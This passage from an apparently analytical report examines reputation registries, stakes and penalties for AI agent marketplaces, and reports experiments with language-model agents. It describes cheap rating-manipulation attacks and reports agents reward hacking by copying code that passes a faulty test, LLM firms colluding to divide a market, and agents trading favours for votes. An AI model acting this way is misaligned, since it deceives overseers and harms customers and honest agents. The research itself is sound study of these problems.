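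After each vote, the system multiplies each auditor's reputation by 0.9, then adds 0.1 if the auditor agreed with the consensus. *TRUST* doesn't give a starting reputation, so the table assumes 0.5. The table compares an auditor who dissents in every early vote with an equally careful one who happens to agree every time.

| Votes so far | Reputation after dissenting / agreeing | Chance that the next dissent is fined |
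|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 28% / 28% |
| 1 | 0.45 / 0.55 | 30% / 25% |
| 3 | 0.36 / 0.64 | 34% / 21% |
| 5 | 0.30 / 0.70 | 37% / 18% |

*TRUST* assumes that honest human auditors err 30% of the time, so about one in 37 would get their first three votes wrong. After five votes, an auditor with this unlucky start is twice as likely as a luckier one to be fined for the same mistake.

The difference in reputation halves about every seven votes on average. With the example payments in *TRUST*, a reward of 6 for agreeing and a fine of 8, the extra fines after the fifth vote would cost the unlucky auditor about 4.4 in total, which is less than one reward. The lost stake may do more lasting harm. *TRUST* chooses auditors and weights their votes in proportion to their stakes, so a fined auditor gets less work and less influence.

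The designers wanted auditors with poor records to face more risk, to encourage consistent accuracy, and those with good records to face enough risk to prevent complacency. But this means that auditors with the best records also risk the least by selling a vote. The designers' calculation raises the lower limit to 0.35, which makes the chance of a fine 36.5% at a reputation of 0.9 and 45.5% at 0.3. This treats the two auditors more equally, mainly by fining the reputable one more often.

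A harder problem is that the consensus may be wrong. Work passes only if auditors with about two thirds of the stake approve it, which means four out of five when their stakes are equal. *TRUST* reports an 84.7% chance that a panel of five passes sound work when each seat has a 10% chance of being malicious and honest auditors err 30% of the time. Its formula gives 39%, because each seat votes correctly only 63% of the time and at least four of the five must do so.

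If a rejection counts as the consensus, an auditor on this panel who rejects sound work without reading it will be on the winning side 84% of the time. With the example payments, that auditor would earn at least 4.4 per vote, while a careful auditor with the lowest reputation would still make a profit but earn only about 2.2.

*TRUST* also includes test items with known answers. These can expose an auditor who rejects everything, if some of the items are sound. Scoring auditors on these items also gives them a reason to look for the truth instead of predicting the vote, as long as they can't tell which items are tests.

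Auditors also have to blame the right agent. When several agents work in a chain, *TRUST* traces a failure back through it and excuses any agent whose bad output was caused by bad input from an earlier agent. This could stop a false-positive cascade, but in the designers' tests it found the real source only 70% of the time. The procedure also blames a damaged message on the agent that received it, so in the translation deal it would blame the translator's agent even if the wholesaler had sent a damaged file.

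## Public reputation registries for AI agents, and agents that discard their identity

A panel's verdict that a seller cheated protects other buyers only if they can find it. ERC-8004, part of the Ethereum Request for Comments series in which developers propose standards for Ethereum, is a standard for public records of AI agents that any buyer can consult. The first registries using the standard opened on January 29, 2026, and by mid-May they listed more than 170,000 agents on three blockchains. Anyone can register or rate an agent without permission from a company like eBay.

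### Three registries and no official score

The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token, which its owner can transfer to someone else. The token can point to a file that describes the agent's services. The owner can also name a wallet for payments.

The reputation registry stores ratings, each with a number and up to two tags for what the number measures, such as uptime. A reviewer can attach a file with details, including proof of payment. Reviewers can revoke a rating, which marks it as revoked but doesn't delete it, and anyone can post a reply.

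An agent asks an independent validator to check a piece of work, and the validator records the result in the validation registry. By May 2026, nobody had deployed this registry on the three blockchains.

The standard has no official score and no penalties. It leaves scoring to whoever reads the ratings, and stakes and slashing to each validation system. Spam blocklists divide the work in much the same way. Readers already score the ratings differently. Quicknode's registry explorer, for example, counts only unrevoked ratings between 0 and 100 that carry a tag it recognizes. A separate Ethereum proposal, ERC-8126, would add a risk score from 0 to 100.

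Under an earlier draft on Ethereum's standards site, a client could rate an agent only with the agent's signed permission, which the agent was supposed to give when it accepted a job. A rival that had never hired the agent couldn't have rated it. A dishonest agent could have withheld permission, but a careful client could have insisted on it before paying. According to the draft, fake clients could still inflate a score. The registries now in use don't require permission.

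### One job from payment to rating

Many agents pay each other through x402, a protocol launched in May 2025 and named after the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". An agent requests a service, and the seller's server replies with a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. A third party called a facilitator checks the payment and settles it on a blockchain, usually in the digital dollar USDC. The buyer has already paid by the time it receives the result, even if the result is filler.

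*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes a standard form of escrow for such jobs. The $60 translation deal would work as follows.

1. The wholesaler's agent creates a job that names the translator, a deadline and an evaluator.
2. The wholesaler's agent pays $60 into escrow. One existing escrow system, the Agent Commerce Protocol, accepts x402 payments for this step.
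3. The translator's agent submits a digital fingerprint of the finished file.
4. If the evaluator accepts the work, the escrow program pays the translator, minus any platform fee. If the evaluator rejects it, the wholesaler gets the $60 back.
5. The evaluator, or a program attached to the job, turns the outcome into a rating on ERC-8004. Crapis and colleagues recommend a positive one after acceptance and a negative or neutral one after rejection.
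6. When another client wants to hire the translator, a program attached to the new job can look up its ratings and block the hire if they are too low.

The last step is an automatic penalty that depends heavily on the evaluator's honesty. The draft allows the client to be the evaluator, so the wholesaler's agent could reject a good translation, keep the file, recover its $60 and leave a bad rating. It could also get its money back by doing nothing until the deadline, because the client is refunded for any job still undecided by then, even if the seller has delivered. For an expired job, the draft suggests a neutral or mildly negative rating and lets others decide whether the client or the seller should get it.

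An independent evaluator avoids this conflict of interest but costs money and can be wrong. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, one developer describes a dispute program that writes each verdict to both the validation and reputation registries. A buyer who checks both could mistake one verdict for two independent findings.

### Who wrote the ratings

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of these registries so far. It covers every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base (a cheaper network that runs on top of Ethereum) up to May 13, 2026.

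| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
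| Rated agents with no other ratings | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

To find Sybil reviewers, the researchers traced each reviewer's wallet to the wallet that first funded it, then to that wallet's first funder, and so on. A new wallet needs some currency to pay transaction fees, so somebody has to send it some. The researchers grouped reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same source, even if they were on different blockchains. They excluded cases where the first funder was a program rather than an ordinary wallet.

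A shared source of funds suggests that wallets are connected but doesn't prove it. Many people buy their first currency from an exchange, so strangers who use the same exchange can have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues don't describe any step that removes exchange wallets. A platform that sets up wallets for its users could also make independent people look connected. *AgentValve* therefore calls the flagged groups "candidate" campaigns. The method can also miss Sybils, since a careful operator can fund each wallet from a different source.

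The behavior of some large groups of reviewers is harder to explain innocently. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, nearly three quarters of all ratings on that chain. Of the scores they gave, 73% were exactly 70. In a separate check of wallets funded by programs, the researchers found 80 on Base that belonged to one operator. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction.

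Some of this may not be fraud. About 41% of the rated agents on Base had no link to a description file, so it's hard to see how a client could have hired them. Many tags on Base concern risk, which suggests that programs were scanning the whole registry and scoring whatever they found. Risk scores can be useful, but they aren't customer reviews, and running one scanner from many wallets makes its scores look like independent opinions.

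Among agents with both flagged and other ratings, the flagged ones raised the average score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and made almost no difference on Base.

### Work that leaves no record

One objection to these findings is that agents do most of their work outside the blockchain. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of USDC payment that x402 uses, but a real client could have paid by card, used another wallet or tried a free service. Also, of 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, 668 pointed to the same escrow program, whose records don't show which registered agent eventually got the money.

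Other evidence suggests that the registries only partly reflect outside activity. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that outside activity leaves measurable traces in the registry, although agents rarely rate each other. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that found many registrations but little operation, with better evidence of operation for a small subset of agents.

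The objection is a good reason not to conclude that registered agents do little business, but it is a weak defense of the scores, because later buyers can't see the missing activity either. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain come with neither proof of payment nor a link to a task, so buyers can't tell an honest client's rating from an invented one. A claimed proof of payment is weak evidence too, because the registry doesn't check it. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that claimed proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings without any evidence.

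### Buying a penalty for a rival

The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its built-in function averages the ratings a reader selects. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Posting a rating costs about 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.4 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.3 cents on Base. The registry blocks ratings only from the agent's own owner and operators, who can get around this with a new wallet.

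Average ratings remain cheap to manipulate even when each rating is limited to between 0 and 100. Suppose a marketplace excludes agents that average less than 90. An agent with n ratings and an average of m drops to 90 after n(m − 90)/90 ratings of zero. An agent below the threshold needs n(90 − m)/10 ratings of 100 to reach it. If each agent has 90 ratings, an excellent agent that averages 100 drops to 90 after 10 zeros, which cost about 3 cents on Base. A poor agent that averages 80 needs 90 perfect ratings to reach the threshold, which cost about 24 cents. A high threshold therefore makes it cheaper to exclude a good rival than to get a poor agent accepted.

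In the earlier example, a rival stood to gain $200 from the translator's suspension but had only a 10% chance of causing it with a false complaint. If a marketplace blocks sellers based on an unfiltered average of ratings, the rival can be almost certain of success for a few cents. In the deterrence condition, this raises q, the chance that an honest seller is punished, to nearly 1. A cheat can also buy good ratings to lower p, its own chance of being punished. Once q exceeds p, penalties favor cheats because they fall more often on honest sellers.

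So far there is little money at stake. Among agents on Base whose payments the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents in total and the mean was $16.74. The researchers did not examine whether manipulated scores had cost any agent business. Marketplaces can also choose which reviewers to count, and they must supply a list of reviewers to use the averaging function. But somebody has to decide who belongs on that list, and the standard's designers expected reputation systems for reviewers that do not exist yet.

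Filtering ratings can create new ways to attack an agent. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) sets a format for ratings and warns that a rating in the wrong format may be capped, ignored or used to move the rated agent into the "COLD" tier. If a stranger's rating can trigger that move, a rival could demote an agent by submitting a rating in the wrong format.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and making ratings more expensive when more money depends on them. A median is less sensitive to a few extreme ratings, but rated agents on Base have only about four ratings each, so five fake ones would usually outnumber the existing ratings and determine the median.

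They also want ratings tied to real payments. This would block reviewers who have never dealt with the agent, but a cheat could still hire itself from a second wallet and lose only the fees. Refunds create another gap under the draft escrow standard. A rival could hire the translator, name itself as evaluator, reject the work, recover its money, and then attach the genuine payment record to a bad rating. The registry could close this gap by accepting ratings only from clients whose payment went through to the seller, but then a buyer who received filler and got a refund couldn't warn anyone.

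*AgentValve* instead has agents extend limited amounts of trust to one another. A cheat can create any number of identities that trust each other, but this doesn't increase the total trust that honest agents extend to the group. An honest newcomer whom nobody knows also lacks honest agents' trust, and must wait until someone is willing to take a risk on it.

### What newcomers pay for cheap names

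Even an accurate rating doesn't deter an agent that can abandon its name. Registering a new name takes little effort, and a single Ethereum transaction registered 182 agents. Economists have studied this problem since the early days of online trade. Gatta and colleagues build their model of agent markets on the classic paper, *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001).

Friedman and Resnick showed that people can sustain a lot of cooperation despite whitewashing if newcomers have to accept worse treatment until they have built a reputation. This includes honest newcomers, because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats. In Friedman and Resnick's model, where players sometimes make mistakes, no other arrangement achieves significantly more cooperation as long as players can change names freely.

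In the translation deal, cheating gains the seller $40. Suppose a new seller must work for $10 less on each of its first five jobs. Starting again under a new name then costs $50, so a seller that cheats once under each name loses money. An honest seller also pays the $50 when it enters the market, and again whenever a wrongful penalty ruins its name. If the risk of a wrongful penalty is 2% per deal, these penalties cost it an average of $1 per deal.

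The dues also limit how severe a reputation penalty can be. A seller that would lose $500 by keeping a damaged name will pay the $50 dues and start again under a new one.

If an entry fee replaced the dues, buyers could trust newcomers immediately, but the fee would keep out sellers who expect to earn too little to cover it. Either system would be hardest on agents that exist for only a few jobs, which is a problem for Tomašev and colleagues' recommendation to use disposable identifiers for temporary tasks.

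### A good reputation raises what an agent can steal

Gatta and colleagues model an agent that decides in every period whether to stay honest or steal what its clients have entrusted to it. Its reputation consists of an average score and the length of the record behind it, both of which attract business. A better reputation makes honesty more valuable because the agent expects more future fees, but it also leads clients to entrust more money to the agent at any one time.

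In the model, v is the volume of business that an agent handles in a period. An honest agent earns a share f of it as a fee. A thief takes a share θ, loses its stake and pays κR to start again. The stake is a fixed share of the volume, and holding it costs the agent a for each dollar locked up, because the money could have earned something elsewhere. If the agent considers only the current period, theft stops paying when the stake is larger than

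(θ − f − κR/v)/(1 − a)

of the volume. The terms have the following roles.

- θ is what theft brings in, so a higher θ requires a larger stake.
- f is subtracted because a thief gives up the current fee.
- κR/v is the cost of restarting as a share of the volume. It matters less as the agent handles more business.
- 1 − a is the deterrent effect of each staked dollar. A thief loses the whole dollar, but an honest agent also loses a by holding it, so the difference between them is only 1 − a.

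Suppose θ is 0.4, f is 0.05, a is 0.02 and κR is 0.05. Let v equal 1 for an agent that handles $10,000 a period, so that κR is $500. The threshold stake is then 0.30/0.98, or about 31% of the volume ($3,061). At that stake, an agent that steals $4,000 loses the stake and pays $500 to restart, which leaves $439. An honest agent earns a $500 fee and pays $61 to hold the stake, which also leaves $439. The table applies the same formula to agents with less business.

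| Volume per period | Could steal | Honest fee | Cost of restarting | Stake needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $400 | $50 | $500 | none |
| $2,000 | $800 | $100 | $500 | $204 (10%) |
| $5,000 | $2,000 | $250 | $500 | $1,276 (26%) |
| $10,000 | $4,000 | $500 | $500 | $3,061 (31%) |

As an agent's reputation grows, the deposit it stakes needs to be a larger percentage of its business. A marketplace that waives deposits for its best-rated sellers could be removing them where theft is most profitable.

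### What the future adds

The threshold counts one period's fee but not what the agent could earn later. Gatta and colleagues' full model includes those later earnings, and its result depends on β, the value that an agent puts on a dollar of next period's income compared with a dollar now.

In the simplest case, reputation changes very slowly, and an honest agent earns roughly the same fee in every period, worth fv/(1 − β) in total. If β is 0.95, the agent with $10,000 of business values its future fees at $10,000. Theft would bring it $3,500 after the cost of restarting, plus the little that a new identity earns, so it has no reason to steal even without a stake. If β is 0.8, the fees are worth only $2,500 and theft pays. A stake of about 11% would be enough to deter it if a new identity attracts 1% as much business as the old one.

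Without a stake, and when reputation changes slowly, a better reputation increases the temptation to steal if θ is larger than f/(1 − β) and reduces it if θ is smaller. In the example, θ equals f/(1 − β) when β is 0.875. An operator that may shut its agent down next month puts a low value on future fees, so its agent may become more dangerous as its ratings improve.

These results assume that a thief takes a long time to rebuild its reputation. If it could do so immediately, it would have the same future whether it stole or not, and only the one-period comparison would matter. This is a realistic concern when a perfect rating costs a fraction of a cent. The 31% stake is therefore a cautious choice for a marketplace that can't prevent fake ratings. A marketplace with reliable ratings could often require a much smaller stake.

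Gatta and colleagues also compare a thief that must start again with no record to one that keeps its old name at a lower score. Having to start again generally deters theft better, because the thief loses the length of its record as well as its score. In an open marketplace, however, a thief can choose whichever option leaves it better off, so deterrence is no stronger than the milder penalty provides.

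### What stakes do to honest agents

In the example, holding the stake costs an honest agent $61, about 12% of its $500 fee. This cost rises quickly when the agent has better uses for its money. If a were about 0.14, holding the required stake would cost the entire fee. The model's assumption that a is smaller than f excludes such cases, and Gatta and colleagues leave the effects of excessive stakes to future work.

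Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. In the model, an agent loses its stake only for theft. If it does poor work, it only receives worse ratings. The stake reduces the profit on each unit of business, so the agent gains less from attracting business through good work and makes less effort. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft. A large stake could increase the wholesaler's main risk, a bad translation, unless the marketplace also slashes sellers for bad work.

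The model has no false positives, so an honest agent never loses its stake. If a thief loses its stake with probability p and an honest agent with probability q in each period, the one-period threshold becomes

(θ − f − κR/v)/(p − q − a).

The table shows the effect on the agent with $10,000 of business.

| Errors | Stake needed | Honest agent's cost of holding it | Expected loss to wrongful slashing | Left of the $500 fee |
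|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (p = 100%, q = 0) | $3,061 | $61 | $0 | $439 |
| p = 95%, q = 2% | $3,297 | $66 | $66 | $368 |
| p = 95%, q = 10% | $3,614 | $72 | $361 | $66 |

With a 10% error rate, honest work barely pays, even though the system catches nearly every thief. These figures also cover only accidental errors. If a low score in a public registry can trigger slashing, rivals can deliberately raise the error rate q.

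### Penalties that follow the operator

A seller that loses its reputation on one blockchain can continue on another without changing its name. Only 629 of the 173,473 agents in Xiong and colleagues' study declared registrations on more than one main network. Among the 159 with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, scores on the two chains had almost no correlation (0.05). Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100.

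*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes linking an agent's identities across blockchains and combining its ratings, so that a good record on one blockchain would count on the others. Its author has an agent on three blockchains, with a separate identity number and score on each and no proof that they belong to the same agent.

Voluntary linking would probably work less well for penalties. An honest operator gains by linking its identities, but a cheat will leave out any that have been punished. Voluntary links can still help if buyers treat every unlinked identity as a newcomer that must accept worse terms until it builds a reputation. Both identities would also have to sign the link. ERC-8004 already lets an agent list identities on other blockchains, but nothing verifies the list, so a cheat could claim a respected agent's identity to benefit from its reputation, or claim a rival's so that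 the rival shares its penalties.

A score that combines ratings from several blockchains is only as reliable as the least reliable of them. A fake rating costs about twenty times as much on Ethereum as on Base, so an attacker would buy it on Base. Xiong and colleagues want each blockchain to have reliable ratings before anyone combines them.

A registry could instead link identities without the operator's consent. Xiong and colleagues suggest limiting the influence of each group of reviewers that shares a source of funds. Penalizing the same groups would catch some cheating agents that change identities, but it would also punish unrelated people who use the same exchange, much as spam blocklists block people who share an internet address with a spammer. Because shared funding is weak evidence, limiting a group's influence on ratings is safer than confiscating its members' stakes.

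The most direct solution is to check who the operator is. Under the draft escrow standard, a program attached to a job can require an identity check before the client pays. Penalties could then apply to the operator under any name, but the marketplace would no longer be fully open.

Friedman and Resnick described a compromise in which each person gets one free pseudonym that they can't replace. Encryption can keep the person's real name secret even from whoever issues the pseudonym. A cheat could no longer start again under a new name, so newcomers wouldn't have to pay dues. But an honest seller couldn't start again after a wrongful penalty either. The translator, which could escape a false accusation for $50 under cheap pseudonyms, would instead need an appeal or a penalty that expires.

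## Language models under peer fines and under a rule-based regulator

Stakes and ratings deter cheating only if agents respond to them. The laboratory evidence on fines comes from people, and the theory of stakes assumes an agent that calculates its gains exactly. Language models may behave differently from both. Researchers have tested them in groups whose members can fine one another and in a market where a program enforces fixed rules.

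### Choosing a group with fines

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted Gürerk and colleagues' experiment for language models. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, as in the original experiment, each agent chose between a group with fines and rewards and a group with neither, and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among its members.

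Agents in the group with fines could spend up to 20 extra tokens on fines and rewards. Each token spent this way had the same effect as in the original experiment. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and nobody imposed fines, and 40 if nobody contributed or fined anyone.

The last column of the table shows the difference between what the contributions should have earned each agent and what it earned. This difference includes both the fines and the cost of imposing them.

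| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with fines | Fines per reward | Lost to fines per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (original study) | 18.3 | 93% | 1.66 | n/a |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 10.6 |
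| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 5.2 |
| o3-mini, low setting | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 1.9 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 2.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 3.4 |

The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each contributed less than every ordinary model. One o1-mini agent correctly explained that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff in a group without fines.

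Every model gave more rewards than fines, whereas people had done the opposite. GPT-4o imposed almost no fines and earned the most. Agents running o3-mini on its high setting lost more to fines than their contributions had added, and ended with fewer than 40 tokens a round. That result and the one for o1-preview each come from a single run. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so other companies' might behave differently.

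### Fines that lowered contributions

The agents chose their own groups, so this experiment can't show whether fines made anyone contribute more. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) compared the same models with and without fines. Six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, played ten rounds of the four-person game used in the laboratory experiments. In the human studies Teo used for comparison, fines had raised last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens.

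| Model size (billions of parameters) | Last round, no fines | Last round, fines | Change | Whom agents mainly fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | little pattern |
| 1.5 | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | high contributors |
| 3 | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | no pattern |
| 7 | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | high contributors |
| 14 | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | high contributors |
| 32 | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | low contributors |

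Most of these models could not have gained 12 tokens, because they were already contributing more than 8 of a possible 20. But that doesn't explain why their contributions fell. A better explanation for some of these models is that they fined the wrong agents. If contributing more leads to more fines, a selfish agent should contribute less.

Teo treats the results on whom the models fined as provisional, because they changed with model size and prompt wording. The software also recorded a zero whenever it couldn't read an agent's answer, so the true amount of punishment may be higher than recorded.

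Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar test on a wider range of small open models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral. Fines reduced final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53% of the tokens available. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on fines. The fines may have discouraged contributions, or agents may have fined each other more because contributions were falling. Fines could do little to raise contributions in four models, which contributed at least 97% of their tokens by the last round even without fines.

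These results may depend heavily on the prompt. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf reversed the order in which the instructions listed the two moves, and one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points.

### Little opportunity for revenge

None of this shows whether agents would get into retaliation spirals. In Teo's groups, agents that received more punishment in one round did not hand out noticeably more in the next (the correlation was between −0.13 and 0.12). But agents never learned who had fined them, and the punishment prompt that Teo published lists only the current round's contributions, so agents may not have seen any earlier fines to retaliate for when they decided whom to punish.

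Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues showed agents the fines from earlier rounds but relabeled the agents every round, so an agent couldn't find the one that had fined it. People in the Zurich experiments were in the same position, and some apparently took revenge on whomever they suspected. Teo's result suggests at most that these small models don't take revenge on suspicion.

In a marketplace, an agent often knows which account complained about it, and its operator can program it to complain back. To test for spirals of retaliation, researchers would have to let agents keep their names, see who fined them, and fine back over many rounds.

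### Newer models with a single punisher

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. In each group of five, only a manager could fine or reward the others. An agent counted as cooperating if it contributed anything at all.

Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one. Most of this increase may have come from communication, because only the groups with a manager could exchange messages. In a separate test with no manager, allowing communication raised Grok 3's cooperation rate from 4.5% to 95%.

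Groups that mixed several models are a fairer comparison, because all of these groups could communicate. With an elected manager, they cooperated at least 99% of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixes that included Qwen Plus, the model most inclined to free ride, and by only half a point in the mix without it. A punisher therefore seems to help mainly when a group contains a persistent free rider.

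When the manager had no salary, only the Claude and Qwen agents privately offered deals, such as favors in exchange for votes. Paying the manager 5 tokens a round led the Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents to do so too. Agents in a marketplace that pays its enforcers could bargain similarly over who gets the job. Seyedin and colleagues ran each version of the experiment only a few times and did not estimate how much the results varied, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

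### Copying a cheat that was caught

Punishing the right agent can still spread cheating if the penalty shows other agents how the offender cheated. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The agents had instructions to report such a problem and not to write code just to pass the test. Agents in teams could see a shared record of their teammates' code.

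The table gives results for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments. The rows come from different experiments, so they are only roughly comparable.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized its author | 68% |
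| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which nearly always rejected it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Agents cheated much less after seeing a cheat rejected than after seeing one accepted. Still, agents that saw a rejected cheat were about eight times as likely to cheat as those that saw only honest work. One reason may be that the rejected code showed them how to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass.

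In most of the experiments, an automatic check accepted any code that passed the tests, so it accepted successful cheats and rejected honest work. In the deterrence condition, p was 0 and q was 1, the worst possible values for a detector. The agents also had no money at stake, and the audit note didn't specify the penalty. The risk of losing a large stake might discourage copying more than this note did.

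Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. After a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, while 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and wants researchers to test whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops the copying. A marketplace could already name a penalized agent and the rule it broke without revealing its method.

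Cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, although that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of the other agents. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An operator may therefore be able to remove most of the carryover by starting a new session, without retraining the model.

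Vaid also showed accepted cheats to gpt-4.1, gpt-5.4, gpt-5.6-sol, gpt-5.6-terra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open models. All of them cheated more except Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. An open marketplace can't rely on such differences, because it doesn't choose which models its traders use.

### A market with a published ladder of penalties

Language models that write their own rules seem to prefer an outside enforcer. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed rules for their group in 30 runs. They often proposed penalties, but always for the simulation or an overseer to impose, and they never proposed that members pay to punish each other.

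In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) built an enforcer of this kind for a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms, each run by a language model, can make the same two products. The price of each product is 100 − Q/2 dollars, where Q is the two firms' combined output of that product. One firm's costs are $40 a unit for the first product and $50 for the second, and the other firm's are the reverse.

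The firms earn more if each makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival.

| | Units of each product | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 73.3 | $63.33 | $1,444 |
| Each firm makes one product | 60 | $70 | $1,800 |

Each firm still has an incentive to break this arrangement. If it also made 20 units of its rival's product, its own profit would rise to $2,000 and the rival's would fall to $1,200. The firms are therefore in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but one in which cooperation breaks a market rule and harms customers.

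The regulator publishes its rules before the first round as a "governance graph", which lists every status a firm can have and every permitted move between statuses.

1. A monitor checks the firms' public output figures for four warning signs: both firms changing output in the same direction at once, their outputs staying unusually similar, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specializing in one product.
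2. If the figures cross fixed thresholds, the monitor opens a case.
3. A second program, the controller, checks whether the published rules allow a penalty and applies it.
4. Before the next round, a notice tells each firm its status and how to improve it. It also gives the other firm's status.

A firm first gets a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. The last step is a suspension, during which the firm can't produce anything. Warnings and suspensions expire. A fined firm can earn a credit with two rounds of better conduct and use it to lower its fine by one level. The programs record every step in a log that nobody can alter later.

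### What the regulator achieved

The researchers ran the market 90 times each with no rules, with a written ban on collusion in the firms' prompts, and with the regulator. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. The researchers graded each run from 0 to 4 by how far it exceeded the competitive levels of specialization and market concentration.

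| | No rules | Written ban | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion grade | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The average grade was lower with the regulator in all six pairings. The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the average for Grok-4 Fast from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

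It is less clear that the fines caused the improvement. In its notices, the regulator also told firms to diversify production and avoid dividing the market, and it repeated this advice when a firm was in trouble. The researchers did not report a test of the notices without fines, so the advice may account for part of the effect.

The threat of penalties alone was rarely enough to deter firms, and the regulator warned or penalized a firm in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also blocked 244 suspensions that its own rules had triggered, because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

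### Errors that nobody counted

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set the monitor's thresholds to keep false positives low, accepting that it would miss some collusion in early rounds. But they don't report how often it penalized an innocent firm. Their condition for deterrence is that the chance of a penalty times its size is at least the gain from collusion. This condition doesn't account for wrongful penalties.

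Dividing the market gains each firm $356 a round, and the lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. If that fine were the only penalty, the monitor would have to catch collusion 56% of the time to offset that gain. If it also fined honest firms 10% of the time, it would have to catch collusion 64% of the time.

The enforcement figures are not enough to calculate the error rate either. About 43 of the regulated runs received grade 1, for mild signs of collusion, and the regulator had acted in at least 34 of them. It may have stopped firms that were starting to divide the market, but it may also have punished firms that were competing normally.

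The second explanation is plausible because honest competition can look like collusion. Suppose each firm's more expensive product cost $60 a unit to make instead of $50. Under ordinary competition, each firm would then supply 80% of the market for its cheaper product. The standard measure of concentration, the sum of the squared market shares, would be 0.68. The regulator withholds relief from penalties when this figure is above 0.65, so a wrongly fined firm could recover its standing only by producing less of its cheaper product. If the firms had identical costs, competition would lead them to produce identical amounts, which is another warning sign.

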